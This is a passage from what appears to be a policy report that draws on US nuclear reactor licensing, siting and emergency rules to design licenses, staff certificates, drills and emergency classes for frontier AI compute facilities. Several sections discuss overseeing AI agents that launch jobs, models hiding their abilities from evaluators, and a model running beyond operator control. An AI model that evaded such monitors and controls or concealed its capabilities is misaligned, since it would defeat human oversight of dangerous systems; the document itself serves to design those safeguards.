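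In 1980 the NRC raised the pass mark to 80 percent overall, with at least 70 percent in every section, and began requiring plants to have an engineer available to advise each shift. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and accredits their training. In 1982 Congress told the NRC to write rules for simulators, which it did in its 1987 revision of Part 55. A simulator must now reproduce how the plant would respond in normal operation and in accidents. If trainees use it for their five required changes to power or reactivity, it must also model the plant's most recent load of fuel.

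The first simulator rules had a flaw that a compute regulator could easily repeat. NRC (1999) explains that the industry standard called for exhaustive testing when a simulator was new, which operators would not normally repeat once it was in use. The 1987 rule assumed that such testing would continue and required companies to schedule it and report the results. The NRC replaced these requirements in 2001 and is still updating its guidance. PolicyRisk's *NRC Updates Guide for Nuclear Plant Operator Training Simulators* (2026) describes an April draft that would adopt the industry's 2018 standard.

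#### Did licensing make reactors safer?

Reactors have run much more smoothly since these reforms. In 1980 a typical American reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times a year, and by the 2000s it typically did so less than once a year. But companies also improved their equipment, maintenance and information sharing over the same period. No comparable group of American power reactors ran with unlicensed crews, so nobody can separate the effect of licensing from other causes.

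A 2015 White House report on occupational licensing found that most studies did not show that licensing improved quality or safety. Most of the occupations it covered are far less dangerous than running a reactor, though, and few use a simulator to test how people handle emergencies.

A license also can't guarantee that its holder will pay attention. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. It later fined 33 of them between $500 and $1,000 each. Because the operators held their own licenses, the NRC could punish them as well as the company.

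The best-supported lesson from Three Mile Island is that the content of training matters. The crew had passed the exam, but neither the exam nor the simulator had prepared them for the accident. Operators now rehearse failures that have happened at other plants, which probably matters more than having the certificate.

### Fewer licensed operators at newer reactors

The crew sizes in 50.54(m) suit large reactors, where people may have to act to keep an accident from getting worse. Some newer designs shut down and cool themselves without help. Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* notes that the NRC had for some time been considering different staffing for small reactors and plants with several modules. In 2021, for example, the NRC accepted the developer NuScale's plan to run up to 12 small reactors from one control room with a crew of three.

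Part 53 is optional and has been in force since April 29, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. The NRC's *10 CFR Part 53* adds a third category of license holder, the "generally licensed reactor operator", for plants that can withstand accidents without human action. The company trains and tests these operators under an NRC-approved program, and anyone who completes it gets the license by rule, without an individual application. An early draft of Part 53 went further and included "certified operators" who would have had no NRC license.

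Two proposals would relax the rules again. The proposed Part 57 for microreactors would support autonomous operation, according to Pillsbury (2026). The NRC's September 2026 proposal would let the agency license control-room staff more flexibly at existing as well as new plants, Hale reports. Neither is final, so plants licensed under Parts 50 and 52 must still follow Part 55.

The NRC's reasoning in Part 53 is useful for licensing compute facilities. The NRC requires less of operators if the company proves that the plant depends less on them. On the example campus, the cloud company could prove this for a switch that cuts off outgoing data within a minute, but not for a new model's behavior, because someone has to look at the test results and decide whether the run should continue.

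### Who is the operator at a compute facility?

In a reactor control room, the same few people watch the instruments, handle the controls and answer to the NRC. At a compute facility, different people do these jobs, often for different companies.

The engineer who launches a training run knows the most about it. But a large developer may have hundreds of such engineers, most of them far from the site, and they have no control over its doors, meters or network connections. The manager who approves the run can refuse it, but probably won't be watching if something goes wrong overnight. The site's own staff are there around the clock and can cut the power. They can see electricity use and network traffic, but usually can't tell what a customer's software is doing.

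AI agents, rather than people, increasingly launch computing jobs. At leading laboratories, they write code, start experiments, read the results and start more experiments. If only the person who types the command needed a license, a developer could avoid the requirement by giving the task to an agent.

One possible way around this is to follow the NRC, which defines "controls" by what the equipment does to the reactor. A compute license could likewise define controls by their effect, as any commands that start or enlarge a frontier workload, send weights off the site, or switch off a protection. A certificate holder would have to authorize each such command, even if an engineer or an agent entered it.

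That suggests two certificates. A *monitor* would work for the cloud company at the site and apply the operating limits there. A *run director* would work for the developer and be responsible for a run's purpose and for deciding whether it should continue. This matches the earlier division between the cloud company's license and the developer's permission.

#### Could an AI agent hold a certificate?

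An AI agent could probably pass the written exam, but much of Part 55 would make no sense for it. The NRC can fine an operator or take away the license, and the Justice Department can prosecute a willful violation, but none of these penalties would deter software. A developer can also change an agent overnight, so its test results may no longer apply. If one model fills both positions on a shift, the same trick or fault could defeat both at once.

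The rule for trainees looks more promising, since it lets an unlicensed person handle the controls while a license holder supervises. But agents work too fast for this kind of supervision. Suppose the agents on the example campus start 2,000 jobs a day and a monitor needs three minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take 100 hours a day, which would require more than four monitors on duty at all times.

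A run director could approve a computing budget for the agents instead of approving each job. Suppose the agents may use a tenth of the campus's computing capacity, or 5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, and each budget covers 10²⁴ operations. They would use up a budget in about five and a half hours, so the director would approve about four a day, reviewing what the agents did with the last budget before approving the next. The agents would need 100 budgets, or about 23 days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. Software would keep a running total for each model, in case many small jobs added up to one large run.

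Agents could also help the monitors by watching thousands of jobs for unusual patterns, which people do badly. An agent should be able to pause a job on its own, but only a person should be able to restart it.

### Existing certificates for AI staff

Microsoft, Belfield and *Certified Safe* propose licenses for companies, data centers, training runs or models. None of the proposals includes an exam for staff.

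Private certificates exist, such as the one in AI governance from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, a membership body. Candidates answer 100 multiple-choice questions about AI law, risk and management, and those who pass then need 20 hours of further education every two years. The certificate is voluntary and has no practical test, so a regulator could learn very little from it about whether someone could handle an emergency in a data center.

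The European Union's AI Act requires companies that use "high-risk" AI systems, for example to screen job applicants, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it lets the companies decide who qualifies. Anthropic's safety policy goes a little further by creating the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties have included reviewing decisions to train and release models. But Anthropic chooses the officer, and no outside body tests the officer or has the power to remove them.

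American engineering boards have already tried licensing software engineers. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, opposed the idea in 1999 as premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. The boards introduced a licensing exam in 2013, but only 81 people took it in its first five sittings, and the boards dropped it in 2019. Few employers required the license, so few engineers had a reason to get one. A compute certificate would avoid that problem if the facility's license required staff to hold one, but the regulator would still have to decide what the exam should cover.

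### A draft certificate for the example campus

The table lists the acts that would require a certificate holder. Ordinary work, such as rendering a film or forecasting the weather, would not require one.

| Act | Who must authorize it |
|---|---|
| Starting a run above 10²⁶ operations | A run director, then a monitor who confirms that the regulator has received notice |
| Continuing after a hold point | A run director, and the regulator as well at the third hold |
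| Loading a model that has not passed its safety tests | A run director and a monitor |
| Opening a fast connection from a training hall to another site | Two monitors |
| Taking a meter, data limit or stop command out of service | Two monitors |
| Giving AI agents a new computing budget | A run director |
| Stopping a job | Any monitor or run director, without asking anyone |

Stopping a job should be the easiest act on the list, because a license holder who needs permission may wait too long. A mistaken stop might cost a few million dollars, but it can't harm the public.

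#### The exam and the simulator

Monitors would take a written exam on the campus's operating limits, network, meters and emergency procedures. Run directors would answer questions on how to count training compute, how to read the results of hacking and weapons tests, and how such tests can mislead. Every section should have a minimum score, as under the NRC's 1980 rules, so that a high score in one area can't make up for failing the part on emergencies.

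A compute simulator would be much cheaper than a reactor's. The control room is mostly software, so the cloud company could run an exact copy of it and connect it to a few spare racks. Examiners could then choose from drills like these:

| Drill | What a good monitor does |
|---|---|
| The control screen shows that a job has stopped, but the hall's electricity use doesn't fall | Treats the job as still running and uses the second way to stop it |
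| Outgoing data jumps to 10 gigabits per second and the automatic switch fails | Disconnects the link first and looks for the cause afterwards |
| The two measures of computing use disagree by 20 percent | Checks the job list within an hour, then looks for the same fault in other halls |
| Software pauses a run at 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations, and a senior executive calls to demand that it continue | Refuses, and records the call |
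| Hundreds of small jobs started by agents turn out to be training the same model | Adds up the operations and asks the run director to explain |

The first drill recreates the misleading light at Three Mile Island. The cloud company should add a drill after every serious incident at any licensed site, so operators would have to share information about their incidents, even with competitors.

Training would have to be shorter than at a reactor. The campus takes only 12 months to build, so an 18-month course would have to begin six months before construction. A three-month course could start in month 9, when the builders have finished the roofs and technicians are installing equipment. Staff would need retraining more often than every two years because the campus's chips and software change quickly. A short quarterly test would cover about six or seven scheduler updates.

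#### How many people the campus would need

The draft operating limits require two monitors on duty at all times. The figures for working time below are assumptions.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to cover for one position | 24 × 365 | 8,760 a year |
| Paid hours for one full-time employee | 40 × 52 | 2,080 a year |
| Vacation, holidays and sick leave | Assumption | 280 hours |
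| Retraining and tests | Assumption | 160 hours |
| Hours left for shifts | 2,080 − 280 − 160 | 1,640 a year |
| People needed for one position | 8,760 ÷ 1,640 = 5.3 | 6 |
| People needed for two positions | 2 × 6 | 12 |

On the same assumptions, a plant with one reactor needs 24 license holders to fill its four positions. If each monitor costs the cloud company $250,000 a year, all 12 cost $3 million a year, about what the campus loses in two idle hours. Putting a pair of monitors in each hall would take 96 people, most of whom would have almost nothing to do.

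The developer could manage with fewer license holders because it can plan most hold points in advance. With four run directors, each would be on call one week in four.

### What a personal license would add

The strongest reason to license individuals is that someone on the site would have both the duty and the right to say no. A monitor who let an unannounced run continue would risk losing their certificate, and could say so to a manager who pressed them to allow it. Federal law already protects nuclear workers who refuse to break nuclear safety law, if they have told their employer why. California's SB 53 protects AI safety staff who report serious dangers, but it doesn't give them the power to stop a run.

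Part 55 weakens this independence in one respect. An operator's license expires when the holder stops working for the company, so an operator who is fired for refusing an order also loses the license. A new employer must then apply for another one, though the NRC can waive the exams for someone with extensive recent experience at a comparable plant. A compute certificate should stay valid when its holder changes employers, subject to a short test on the new site's equipment. The regulator would also need a shared register, so that someone who lost a certificate for misconduct could not start again elsewhere unnoticed. The NRC keeps operators' files for ten years after the license ends, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Updates Records for Advanced Nuclear Reactor Licenses* (2026).

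Holding individuals personally responsible can also be unfair. If a developer lies about a run, the monitor sees only electricity use and a false declaration. Punishing the monitor would protect the people who made the decision, much as blaming the crew at Three Mile Island would have drawn attention away from the valve, the light and the simulator. Monitors should be responsible for the equipment they can see, and run directors should be responsible for the accuracy of their declarations.

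The lack of an agreed body of knowledge is a bigger problem for run directors than for monitors. The physics in the reactor exam has barely changed in fifty years. Experts still disagree about how to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities, so the correct answer to an exam question on the subject might change within a year. A regulator that tested run directors on today's methods could certify people who know those methods well and trust them too much.

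Compute facilities also have few emergencies in which a person's quick reaction matters. The crew at Three Mile Island had about two hours to notice the open valve. A thief with a fast connection could take a whole model in 27 minutes, so an automatic switch has to act first. A model's new abilities, by contrast, build up over days of training, which leaves time to call in a specialist who doesn't work shifts. The people on duty would mainly handle unclear cases, such as conflicting meter readings or a customer whose explanation sounds wrong.

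The arrangement in Part 53 for generally licensed operators therefore suits monitors well. The cloud company would train and test them under a program the regulator had approved, and the regulator's inspectors would watch some of the drills. Run directors make the more important decisions, but nobody could yet write a reliable exam for them. The regulator could approve them individually, based on their experience and how they handle a simulated hold point. It could also require the developer to give them written authority to stop a run.

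## Siting and emergency planning: what has no counterpart for compute

If a reactor's equipment and crew fail to stop an accident, distance still gives people outside some protection. The NRC's siting rules keep reactors away from large towns. Its emergency planning rules require companies and governments to decide in advance how to shelter or evacuate the people who live closer. The July 2026 proposal would loosen both sets of rules, but the existing ones remain in force.

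### How distance protects people near a reactor

Radioactive material that escapes from a reactor drifts downwind in a plume that thins as it spreads. Collins, Grimes and Galpin (1978), in *Planning Basis for the Development of State and Local Government Radiological Emergency*, calculated that the dose is inversely proportional to distance raised to a power between 1.5 and 3, depending on the weather. The table uses 1.5 and starts with a dose of 25 rem at one mile.

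| Distance from the reactor | Whole-body dose in two hours |
|---|---|
| 1 mile | 25 rem |
| 2 miles | 8.8 rem |
| 5 miles | 2.2 rem |
| 10 miles | 0.8 rem |
| 20 miles | 0.28 rem |

Part 100 of the NRC's regulations uses this effect to set three distances. The first is to the edge of the exclusion area, the land the company controls, where the safety analysis applies its 25-rem test. The second is to the outer edge of the low population zone, which surrounds the exclusion area and has few enough residents that officials could shelter or evacuate them in time. A person at that outer edge must not receive more than 25 rem while the whole radioactive cloud passes. The third is to the nearest town of more than about 25,000 people, which must be at least one and a third times as far from the reactor as the zone's outer edge, or four miles away if the zone extends three miles.

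For older plants and testing reactors, eCFR's *Determination of exclusion area, low population zone, and population center distance* adds a 300-rem limit on the dose to the thyroid, which absorbs radioactive iodine. eCFR's *Non-seismic siting criteria*, which covers applications since 1997, keeps the three distances and states a general preference for thinly populated areas, though the NRC may accept a more populated site for safety, environmental or economic reasons. Part 53 applies the same 25-rem test at the edge of the exclusion area, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the rule, *Population-related considerations*.

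### The 10-mile and 50-mile zones

In 1976 state radiation officials asked the NRC to name the worst accident they should plan for. Collins and Grimes led a task force from the NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The task force looked for the distance within which advance planning would reduce people's doses in a wide range of accidents, rather than choosing a single accident. It used the EPA's protective action guides as its benchmark. These are the projected doses at which officials should act, and were then 1 to 5 rem for the whole body and 5 to 25 rem for the thyroid.

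The task force collected safety analyses of design basis accidents for 129 reactors. At 10 miles, the typical whole-body dose was about a tenth of a rem, well below the guides, but the thyroid dose exceeded 5 rem for about 30 percent of the reactors.

A core melt was more serious. The chance of exceeding the guides was about 70 percent at two miles, 40 percent at five and 30 percent at 10. The task force nevertheless set its first emergency planning zone at about 10 miles, because the chance of very large doses dropped sharply at about that distance. Officials who had planned in detail for 10 miles could also extend their response farther if necessary.

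The second zone, of about 50 miles, protects food and water. Cows that graze on contaminated grass concentrate iodine in their milk, so Collins and colleagues put the thyroid dose from milk at about 300 times the dose from breathing the same air. They expected health officials to start protecting milk once an infant's thyroid might receive 1.5 rem. The radius depended partly on that policy choice, since 25 miles would have been enough if the existing threshold of 10 rem had stayed.

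Emergency planning became a condition of getting a license after the Three Mile Island accident. The governor had advised only pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, but about 140,000 people left. The NRC's *Emergency Planning* (1980) required companies to submit their own emergency plans, along with those of state and local governments, for review by the NRC and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). A company must now be able to alert state and local officials within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency. It must hold a successful exercise before the reactor starts up, and it rehearses with the surrounding governments every two years after that.

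### Shoreham

This rule gave local governments a power nobody had planned to give them. The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) finished its Shoreham reactor, on the north shore of Long Island, in 1984. According to the Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening*, the plant was ten years late and cost $5.3 billion, more than 80 times its original budget.

In February 1983 Suffolk County stopped work on an emergency plan, and New York State later took the same position. Both argued that Long Island's shape made a safe evacuation impossible. John Roberts, then a White House lawyer, explained in the memo *Shoreham Nuclear Plant* (1986) that the NRC would not license the Shoreham plant without a plan that had been tested in an exercise, and the county refused to take part in one. LILCO could run low-power tests but could not sell electricity.

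The NRC tried to remove the obstacle in October 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Eases Curbs on A-Plant Licenses* reported that the commissioners voted 5 to 0 to let the agency review an emergency plan written by the company alone. They relied on what they called the "realism doctrine", the assumption that state and local officials would do their best to protect people in a real emergency, whatever they had said beforehand. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1988. The rule helped Seabrook, in New Hampshire, open in 1990 although neighboring Massachusetts had refused to plan for an accident there.

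The change came too late for Shoreham. In May 1988 LILCO agreed to give the plant to the state for $1 in return for higher electricity rates, and it signed a revised deal in early 1989. According to Lochbaum (2012) in *Fission Stories #74*, LILCO had by then convinced FEMA that an evacuation could work. The NRC issued the operating license in April 1989, about six weeks after LILCO agreed to close the plant.

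Suffolk County had good reason to worry about evacuation, since Long Island has few routes out. But the dispute peaked only after the company had spent billions of dollars, and ratepayers bore much of the loss. If a license requires an agency's cooperation, that agency can block it by doing nothing, so a compute regulator should be careful about whose cooperation it requires.

### Zones that end at the fence

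A smaller reactor contains less radioactive material, so its plume becomes harmless sooner. Since December 2023, 10 CFR 50.160 has allowed emergency planning zones sized to the risk for small reactors and those not cooled by ordinary water. The zone covers the area where a person might receive more than 1 rem over 96 hours and where people would need to take prompt, preplanned action. The calculation accounts for how likely each accident is.

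By a rough estimate from the formula behind the earlier table, a release that causes 25 rem at one mile causes 1 rem at about 8.5 miles. If a small reactor released one hundredth as much, the dose would fall to 1 rem at about 0.4 miles, which could be within the site boundary. If it is, the NRC does not need FEMA's findings on emergency plans for the surrounding area.

The July proposal would open 50.160 to reactors of every size. According to the NRC, most zones would extend between 2 and 10 miles, and reactors producing less than 300 megawatts of heat could have a zone that ended at the site boundary. The proposal would eliminate the 50-mile zone, but companies would still have to explain how they would keep people from consuming contaminated food and water. Applicants would have to consult state and local governments but would no longer submit those governments' plans. A company that later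 wanted to change its zone would first need the agreement of the governments concerned, so those governments would keep some of the power that Suffolk County used.

The NRC's two main reasons are that later research found the 1978 analysis too pessimistic and that evacuation can itself be dangerous. More than 50 hospital patients died during or soon after the evacuation around Fukushima. The agency also admits that estimates of where small doses occur can be wrong by kilometers, which matters a great deal when the whole zone is less than two miles wide.

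The siting rules would also become graded. A reactor would be "Tier 1" if a severe accident with no safety equipment working would cause a dose of less than 25 rem at the edge of the exclusion area. Applicants for Tier 1 reactors could investigate the site in less detail. All other reactors would be "Tier 2" and remain subject to the existing requirements. Applicants could build either kind in a more populated area if they showed that the benefits, such as reusing the site of an old coal plant, justified the added risk.

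The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supports grading but found that the draft guidance's test for Tier 1 does not make clear whether applicants must consider a runaway chain reaction that the reactor fails to shut down. In some very small reactors, such an event could be much worse than a loss of cooling.

### Why no radius follows for AI

All these rules depend on harm decreasing with distance. The hazards of a frontier compute facility come from software, and a copied model works as well 5,000 miles away as next door. In the plume formula, the exponent on distance would be zero, so any threshold for harm would put either everyone on Earth inside the zone or no one.

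If a thief stole a model from the example campus and used it to attack a hospital's computers, the victims would be wherever the hospital is. Moving the campus from five to 50 miles from the nearest city would not make the people in that city any safer from the attack. Grading requirements by facility size wouldn't help either, because a thief who copies the weights from a single rack gets the same model as one who copies them from a hall with 62,500 accelerators.

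AI can cause harm in a particular place if it controls something there, such as a local power grid. But the people at risk live near the grid, and the data center may be in another state.

For a compute facility, the closest substitute for distance is time to respond. A plume usually takes one to four hours to travel 10 miles, which gives officials a chance to act. On the example campus, the limit on outgoing data would give them about 18 days before a thief had a whole model. The operator's closed network also resembles the exclusion area in that one company controls everything inside it. Unlike a plume, however, stolen weights do not become less dangerous as they spread.

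### The local effects of data centers

A data center does affect its neighbors in other ways. At full load the example campus would use about 8.8 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, roughly as much as 800,000 American homes. On-site gas turbines would emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. Some cooling systems evaporate large amounts of water, and fans and generators can be loud.

The dispute in Memphis was over gas turbines that xAI ran without air permits to help power its first Colossus site. County officials treated the turbines as temporary equipment that did not need permits for the first 364 days. The Southern Environmental Law Center photographed as many as 35 turbines from the air, and in June 2025 it announced plans to sue on behalf of the NAACP. In July the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines, with limits on their emissions.

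In Tucson, Arizona, the dispute over a large data center called Project Blue was about water and electricity. The data center would have needed city water, and in August 2025 the city council voted unanimously against annexing its site. The developer switched to a cooling system that uses much less water and continued with the project outside the city.

Neither dispute depended on what the computers would calculate. The turbines would produce the same pollution if the halls were forecasting the weather, so air, water, noise and zoning rules are the right way to handle such disputes. Local officials can also apply many of those rules before construction, when a refusal costs much less than it did at Shoreham. If a compute license required a local emergency plan, opponents of a site's water use could block the license by refusing to help with the plan, and the regulator would be deciding a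 dispute about water under a law meant to control dangerous models.

### What location does decide

Location determines whose laws apply and who can enforce them. An American inspector could enter the example campus under its license and go to court if the operator refused. At a campus abroad, the inspector would need the host government's consent, even if an American company owned every chip. A foreign government could also seize the equipment or demand access to the model weights. Within the United States, a company can put its data halls in one state and its turbines in another, as xAI has done near Memphis, so that neither state regulates the whole site.

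Location affects physical security too. A remote site is easier to watch but may be an hour from the nearest police station. Floods and earthquakes matter mainly if they could disable the meters or data limits while the accelerators kept running. A regulator could settle these questions early, as the NRC does with an early site permit, but it would not need to consider how many people live nearby.

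### Existing plans for AI emergencies

The map of zones is only one part of a reactor's emergency plan. Collins and colleagues thought the most important part was good communication with authorities who already knew what they would do. A compute facility needs that as much as a reactor does.

Governments have begun to set up procedures for sharing information about AI incidents and responding to them. In January 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a voluntary guide to sharing information about attacks on AI systems. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for agencies to add AI to the government's procedures for cyber incidents. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death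 or serious injury. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers five days to report a serious security breach, including the theft of model weights.

These deadlines suit investigators better than emergency responders. SB 53's definition of an incident covers stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury, so a developer whose dangerous model was stolen could have no duty under that clause to report it until someone was hurt. A reactor operator must declare an emergency while harm is still only possible.

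A 2025 report from the research institute RAND on losing control of AI systems recommended shared definitions, agreed warning signs and clear procedures for passing warnings upward. Another RAND paper that year considered how governments could fight a hostile AI that had already spread around the world, for example by shutting down much of the internet. It found that such measures might fail and could do enormous damage, so there is good reason to concentrate on the first hours of an incident.

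### Four emergency classes for the example campus

The NRC sorts reactor emergencies into four classes of increasing severity, each with its own response. The reactor definitions in the table are shortened from NRC's *Emergency Classification*. The entries for the campus are a draft.

| Class | At a reactor | On the example campus | First response on the campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | Safety could decline, but no release needs action off the site | Someone repeatedly tries and fails to reach the stored weights | Monitors check related systems and tell the regulator the same day |
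| Alert | Safety has declined substantially, or could; any release would be very small | An intruder enters the monitoring network | Specialists come in, no new frontier jobs start, and the regulator hears within 15 minutes |
| Site area emergency | Major protections have failed or probably will; doses beyond the site should stay below the guides | An intruder reaches the weights, or both ways of stopping a job fail while an untested model is running | Staff cut outside connections and power to the affected hall, and the developer warns other sites that hold the model |
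| General emergency | The core is badly damaged and material may escape, or staff have lost physical control of the plant | A usable copy of the weights has left, or a model is running beyond the operator's control | The government warns everyone on an agreed list, and cloud companies search for copies |

The two highest emergency classes for a reactor differ in whether radiation doses beyond the site are likely to exceed the protective action guides. On a compute campus, the distinction depends on whether a usable model has got out, which staff can judge without measuring any distance.

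The list in the last row replaces the map, and its entries should depend on what the model can do. If the model is good at hacking, the first calls should go to the makers of widely used software and the companies that run power grids and banks. If it could help someone make a biological weapon, the first calls should go to health agencies and companies that sell synthetic DNA. The developer could update the list whenever it updates the hazard inventory in the safety analysis.

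Reactor emergency deadlines would be too slow for the theft of a model over a fast connection. A reactor crew has 15 minutes to recognize and declare an emergency and another 15 to notify state and local officials. In those 30 minutes, a thief could copy the entire model. On the campus, the automatic switch would therefore cut the connection first, and people would declare the emergency afterward.

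Companies may hesitate to declare an emergency that could alarm their customers. The triggers should therefore be things a monitor can observe, and the monitor should be able to declare any class of emergency without an executive's approval. Notices of the two lower classes could stay confidential, partly to avoid telling an intruder that staff had noticed.

The campus should hold its first exercise with outside agencies before it runs a frontier workload, and repeat it about every six months, which is how often the owner re-equips a hall. At least one exercise a year should begin at night without warning, to test whether the people on the list answer their phones. If an agency refuses to take part, the regulator could let its own staff play that agency's role so that the refusal does not keep the campus closed.

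Some compute sites would need fewer emergency classes. The NRC uses only the middle two, alert and site area emergency, for facilities that make nuclear fuel or handle other nuclear materials. A compute site that held only models with public weights could omit every trigger based on theft, because anyone could already download those weights legally.

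## Keeping reviews fast: what slowed reactor licensing and what the reforms changed

A compute license that required every exam, exercise and change review suggested so far would give the regulator a lot of work, and reviews could become very slow. Opponents of AI licensing often argue that this happened to nuclear power. Some mean that licensing made American reactors too expensive to build, and others that the NRC became too rigid to approve anything new. The evidence is stronger for the second claim.

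### What made American reactors expensive

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected the costs of 349 reactors in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea, or 58 percent of all reactors built. They used "overnight" costs, which are what a plant would cost if it were built instantly and its owner paid no interest. Costs rose rapidly in the United States and much more slowly in many other countries, and they fell in South Korea. They concluded that nuclear technology has no built-in tendency to become more expensive.

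If so, regulation is an obvious possible explanation for what happened in the United States. According to a summary by the Breakthrough Institute, the pro-nuclear think tank where two of the three authors worked, cost and construction time both rose sharply for plants that were unfinished when the Three Mile Island accident happened. The institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* puts these plants at about a third of the American fleet. The NRC was adding requirements at the time, and builders had to change plants they had already partly built.

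But results varied widely under the same regulator. St. Lucie 2 in Florida, also under construction in 1979, took six years to build and cost about $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, a competitive price for a large power station. South Korea also differs from the United States in more than licensing, because one company designs, builds and runs all its reactors.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, objected that the study's data were selective and that overnight costs leave out interest. Interest matters a lot in a dispute about delay. Suppose a plant has an overnight cost of $5 billion, spent evenly over the construction period, and lenders charge 8 percent a year. The owner ends up paying about $6.4 billion if construction takes six years and about $8.2 billion if it takes twelve. The overnight cost is the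 same in both cases, so a study based on it would miss much of the harm that a slow regulator or builder can do.

In 2020 Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at MIT used five decades of data to study why American reactors had become more expensive to build. "Soft" costs outside the standard reactor hardware, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. At recent plants, workers' productivity was as low as one-thirteenth of what the industry had expected. Regulation therefore looks like one cause among several, but its share may be larger than these figures indicate, because some of the supervision is there to produce the inspections and records that safety rules require.

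### What an application costs

According to the National Academies, a company that wants an operating license or a combined license pays the NRC many tens of millions of dollars in fees. It also spends many hundreds of millions on the tests, analyses and documents that support its application. It spends this money before it knows whether the NRC will accept the design.

NuScale, which develops small water-cooled reactors, is the best-known example. The company says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work preparing its first design application. The NRC accepted the application in March 2017 and finished its safety evaluation in August 2020, but the rule certifying the design did not take effect until February 2023. In November 2023, NuScale and a group of towns in the western United States canceled the first plant, because the expected price of its electricity had risen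 from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour and too few towns wanted to buy it. The NRC approved a more powerful version of the design in May 2025 after a review of less than two years.

Oklo, which develops small fast reactors, applied for a combined license in March 2020. It did not use the detailed risk method that the industry and the Energy Department had developed for new designs, because it considered the method too complicated for such a small reactor. According to the National Academies, the NRC was willing to evaluate the application without it, but stopped because Oklo had not answered its questions adequately. The NRC denied the application in January 2022, 22 months after Oklo applied, but left the company free to apply again. A regulator has to be able to reject an incomplete application, but it should be able to do so in weeks.

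Getting a license has also proved much easier than finishing a plant. By 2018 the NRC had issued combined licenses for 14 large reactors, but companies have completed only two, Vogtle 3 and 4. They shelved the others, including two in South Carolina on which the owners had spent about $9 billion. Cheap natural gas and weak demand for electricity had made most of these projects uneconomical.

### Why reviews slow down

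The NRC wrote most of its rules for water-cooled reactors, so a company with another design has had to ask for exemptions from the rules that don't fit. Each request needs its own justification and review. According to the National Academies, adapting the existing rules to each new type of reactor would have been a huge undertaking, so Congress asked for a set of rules that could cover any technology. A compute regulator could make the same mistake by writing its rules around graphics processors or around models that produce text.

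Existing companies do not always want such rules changed. The National Academies found that owners of operating reactors valued stability, so they generally supported new risk methods only to adjust or supplement the old rules. It also found that some developers of new reactors wanted to depart much further from those rules. A rule can therefore survive even when everyone agrees it is out of date, because the companies that know it best have already paid to comply with it.

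Hourly fees, which get much of the blame for slow reviews, do more damage by making the cost unpredictable, since a small developer cannot know how many questions the staff will ask. The NRC recovers more than 90 percent of its budget from the companies it regulates, and in Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), President Trump accused it of running "prolonged timelines that maximize fees". But Congress sets that budget, and the NRC cannot keep extra fee income, so a slow review mainly changes which companies pay.

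A more convincing explanation is that an official who approves an unsafe reactor may face a public inquiry, while one who asks for another six months of analysis usually faces no consequences. The executive order would give the NRC a reason to hurry by capping the fees it can recover. If 30 reviewers worked full time for six months after the cap was reached, the NRC would lose roughly $10 million at the full 2025 rate of about $320 an hour. Managers might approve a weak application to avoid that loss.

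Requirements also build up over time. A regulator usually adds one after an accident or a near miss, and nobody has the job of removing it once it stops being useful. To counter this, another of President Trump's orders told agencies to give rules an expiry date. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule* (2026) explains that several NRC regulations will expire automatically on January 8, 2027, under stated conditions, and some future regulations will carry similar dates. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) withdrew part of this plan before it took effect.

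Expiry dates would suit some compute rules. A training threshold becomes outdated quickly, and if it lapsed after two years, the regulator would have to reconsider it. But an expiry date would be dangerous for a rule that protects model weights, because an understaffed regulator could lose the rule by failing to renew it in time.

Hearings can add years to licensing when they begin only after the staff have finished their own review. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that under a final rule from October 2026, a hearing will start as soon as practicable after the NRC admits an objection and will follow one of three tracks, depending on the application's complexity. The NRC aims to finish most hearings in about a year and the simplest in about six months. It must also publish a completion date when it announces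 the opportunity for a hearing. Earlier hearings may be harder for opponents, who would have to argue about an application that the company and the staff are still revising.

### Vogtle's overrun

In 2012, when the NRC licensed Vogtle 3 and 4, their owners expected to spend about $14 billion and to have both reactors running by 2017. The project cost about $35 billion, and Unit 4 started running in 2024. The license review took almost four years, but the seven-year delay came entirely after the NRC issued the licenses.

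Most of the known causes have little to do with licensing. Westinghouse had a certified design but had not finished the detailed drawings when work started. American companies had not begun a new reactor in decades, so they had few experienced workers and suppliers. A factory in Louisiana delivered large prefabricated sections late, some with defects or missing paperwork. Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017, and in 2021 workers had to redo a lot of electrical cabling.

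Similar trouble occurred under other regulators, and large reactors of a new type seem to overrun almost everywhere. Chinese builders finished the first reactor of Vogtle's design, at Sanmen, more than four years late. France's Flamanville 3 reactor, which uses a different design, started up about 12 years late.

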